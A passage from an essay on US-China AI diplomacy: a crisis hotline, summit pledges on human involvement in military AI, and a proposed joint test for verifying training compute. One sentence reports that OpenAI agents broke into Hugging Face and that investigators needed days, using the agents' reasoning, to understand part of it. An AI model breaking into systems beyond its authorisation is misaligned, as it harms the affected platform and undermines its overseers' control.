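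Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone." Berkowitz found it unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

The staffing matters because whoever answers will need technical advice quickly. Zhang asks how the two governments would tell whether a cyberattack by a highly autonomous AI system was a malfunction, a crime or an act of state. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. If they had attacked a Chinese platform instead, Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe an American official who called it an accident. Even METR's investigators, with access to the agents' reasoning, needed six days at OpenAI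 to work out part of what happened.

Lonergan notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) that the September agreement has no provisions for enforcement or verification and restrains neither country, so she does not count it as arms control. She prefers to judge it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and may prevent an accident from escalating. By that standard it is a reasonable beginning, but the two countries have not agreed when to use the channel, so it won't build much confidence.

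Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed how to define them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to address security risks together and keep AI under human control.

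Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a firmer result the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. But he also said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions," and that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human. The first rule is broader than the other two. A drone that picks out and destroys a single truck has made a military decision, but hardly anyone would call the strike a major operation. Bessent also didn't explain what a human has to do to be involved, so his wording could cover an officer who approves a thousand targets in an hour.

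The agreement extends one from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither rule is easy to verify, because a software update could remove the human operator after an inspector had seen one at the console.

### A joint test that nobody has run

American and Chinese teams do not appear to have jointly tested an AI verification method or evaluated a frontier model for their governments. The British and American institutes, by contrast, tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI together in 2024, and a network of government institutes, which does not include China's, has run several joint exercises. This work helps testers agree on methods, but allies have little reason to suspect one another of cheating.

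An AI version of the 1988 experiment could be modest. Each country could use 1,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which Bessent says are the most advanced that China can buy under license. The host would train a model on public data for a day and keep a sealed record of the computing used. Visitors would estimate the total from power and network measurements taken outside the machines, and then both sides would open the record. At the speeds used earlier for compute accounting, the run would use about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a three-hundredth of the European threshold for systemic risk. Neither side would have to reveal a valuable model or a new chip.

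The host could also run other work disguised as training, or training disguised as other work, without telling the visitors which was which. After enough trials, both governments would know how often the method failed, and would have seen it fail or succeed on their own equipment. The results would go out of date much faster than those from 1988, because training methods will change in a way that the rock under Kazakhstan has not. The governments would therefore have to repeat the joint test regularly, which is harder to arrange than a single event.

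### Preparing before the politics is ready

The case for starting now is that governments can change their minds faster than engineers can build instruments, as they did before the Geneva talks of 1958. By 1988 the scientists had seismographs, the cable method and years of contact with one another, so they could act within months when the politics improved. Amodo makes the same argument for AI, and wants governments to be able to prove claims about AI development whether or not they choose to.

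Panda and McKeon add a reason that does not depend on a treaty. The more harm a technology could do, the more dangerous it is for a government to ignore the worst case, which is why American planners never stopped worrying about a Soviet first strike. AI has many such worst cases, including a rival secretly crossing an important threshold first. Even a partial way to check what the rival is doing could give officials something better to plan around than the worst case.

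The obvious objection is that politics has been the main obstacle to nuclear verification, as Panda and McKeon themselves say, and that better instruments will not make a president want an agreement. In KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, President Trump says he does not want to work with Xi on governing AI at all. The history of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty also seems to support the objection. The relationship between the two governments changed more than anything else between 1974 and 1990, and seismologists who had been right for years about the rock in Kazakhstan had to wait for that change.

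But technical work has also changed the politics a little. Officials who opposed a test ban could say that the Soviet Union would never admit inspectors, until private American scientists set up seismographs near Semipalatinsk. Preparation is also cheap. A verification program that cost $50 million a year for a decade would total $500 million, a little over 0.1% of the Federation of American Scientists' $400 billion figure for current investment in AI data centers. The program would be worth funding even if a serious negotiation were unlikely.

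A more troubling objection is that research can become an excuse for delay. Every method has errors, so an official who dislikes an agreement can always ask for a better method. The Reagan administration insisted on the cable when many seismologists thought seismic instruments were good enough, and historians can still argue about whether it wanted greater certainty or was trying to gain time. A government today could fund AI verification generously and cite the unfinished research as its reason not to negotiate. Scientists can't prevent this, but they can make it harder by getting both governments to say, before a joint test, how large an error they would accept.
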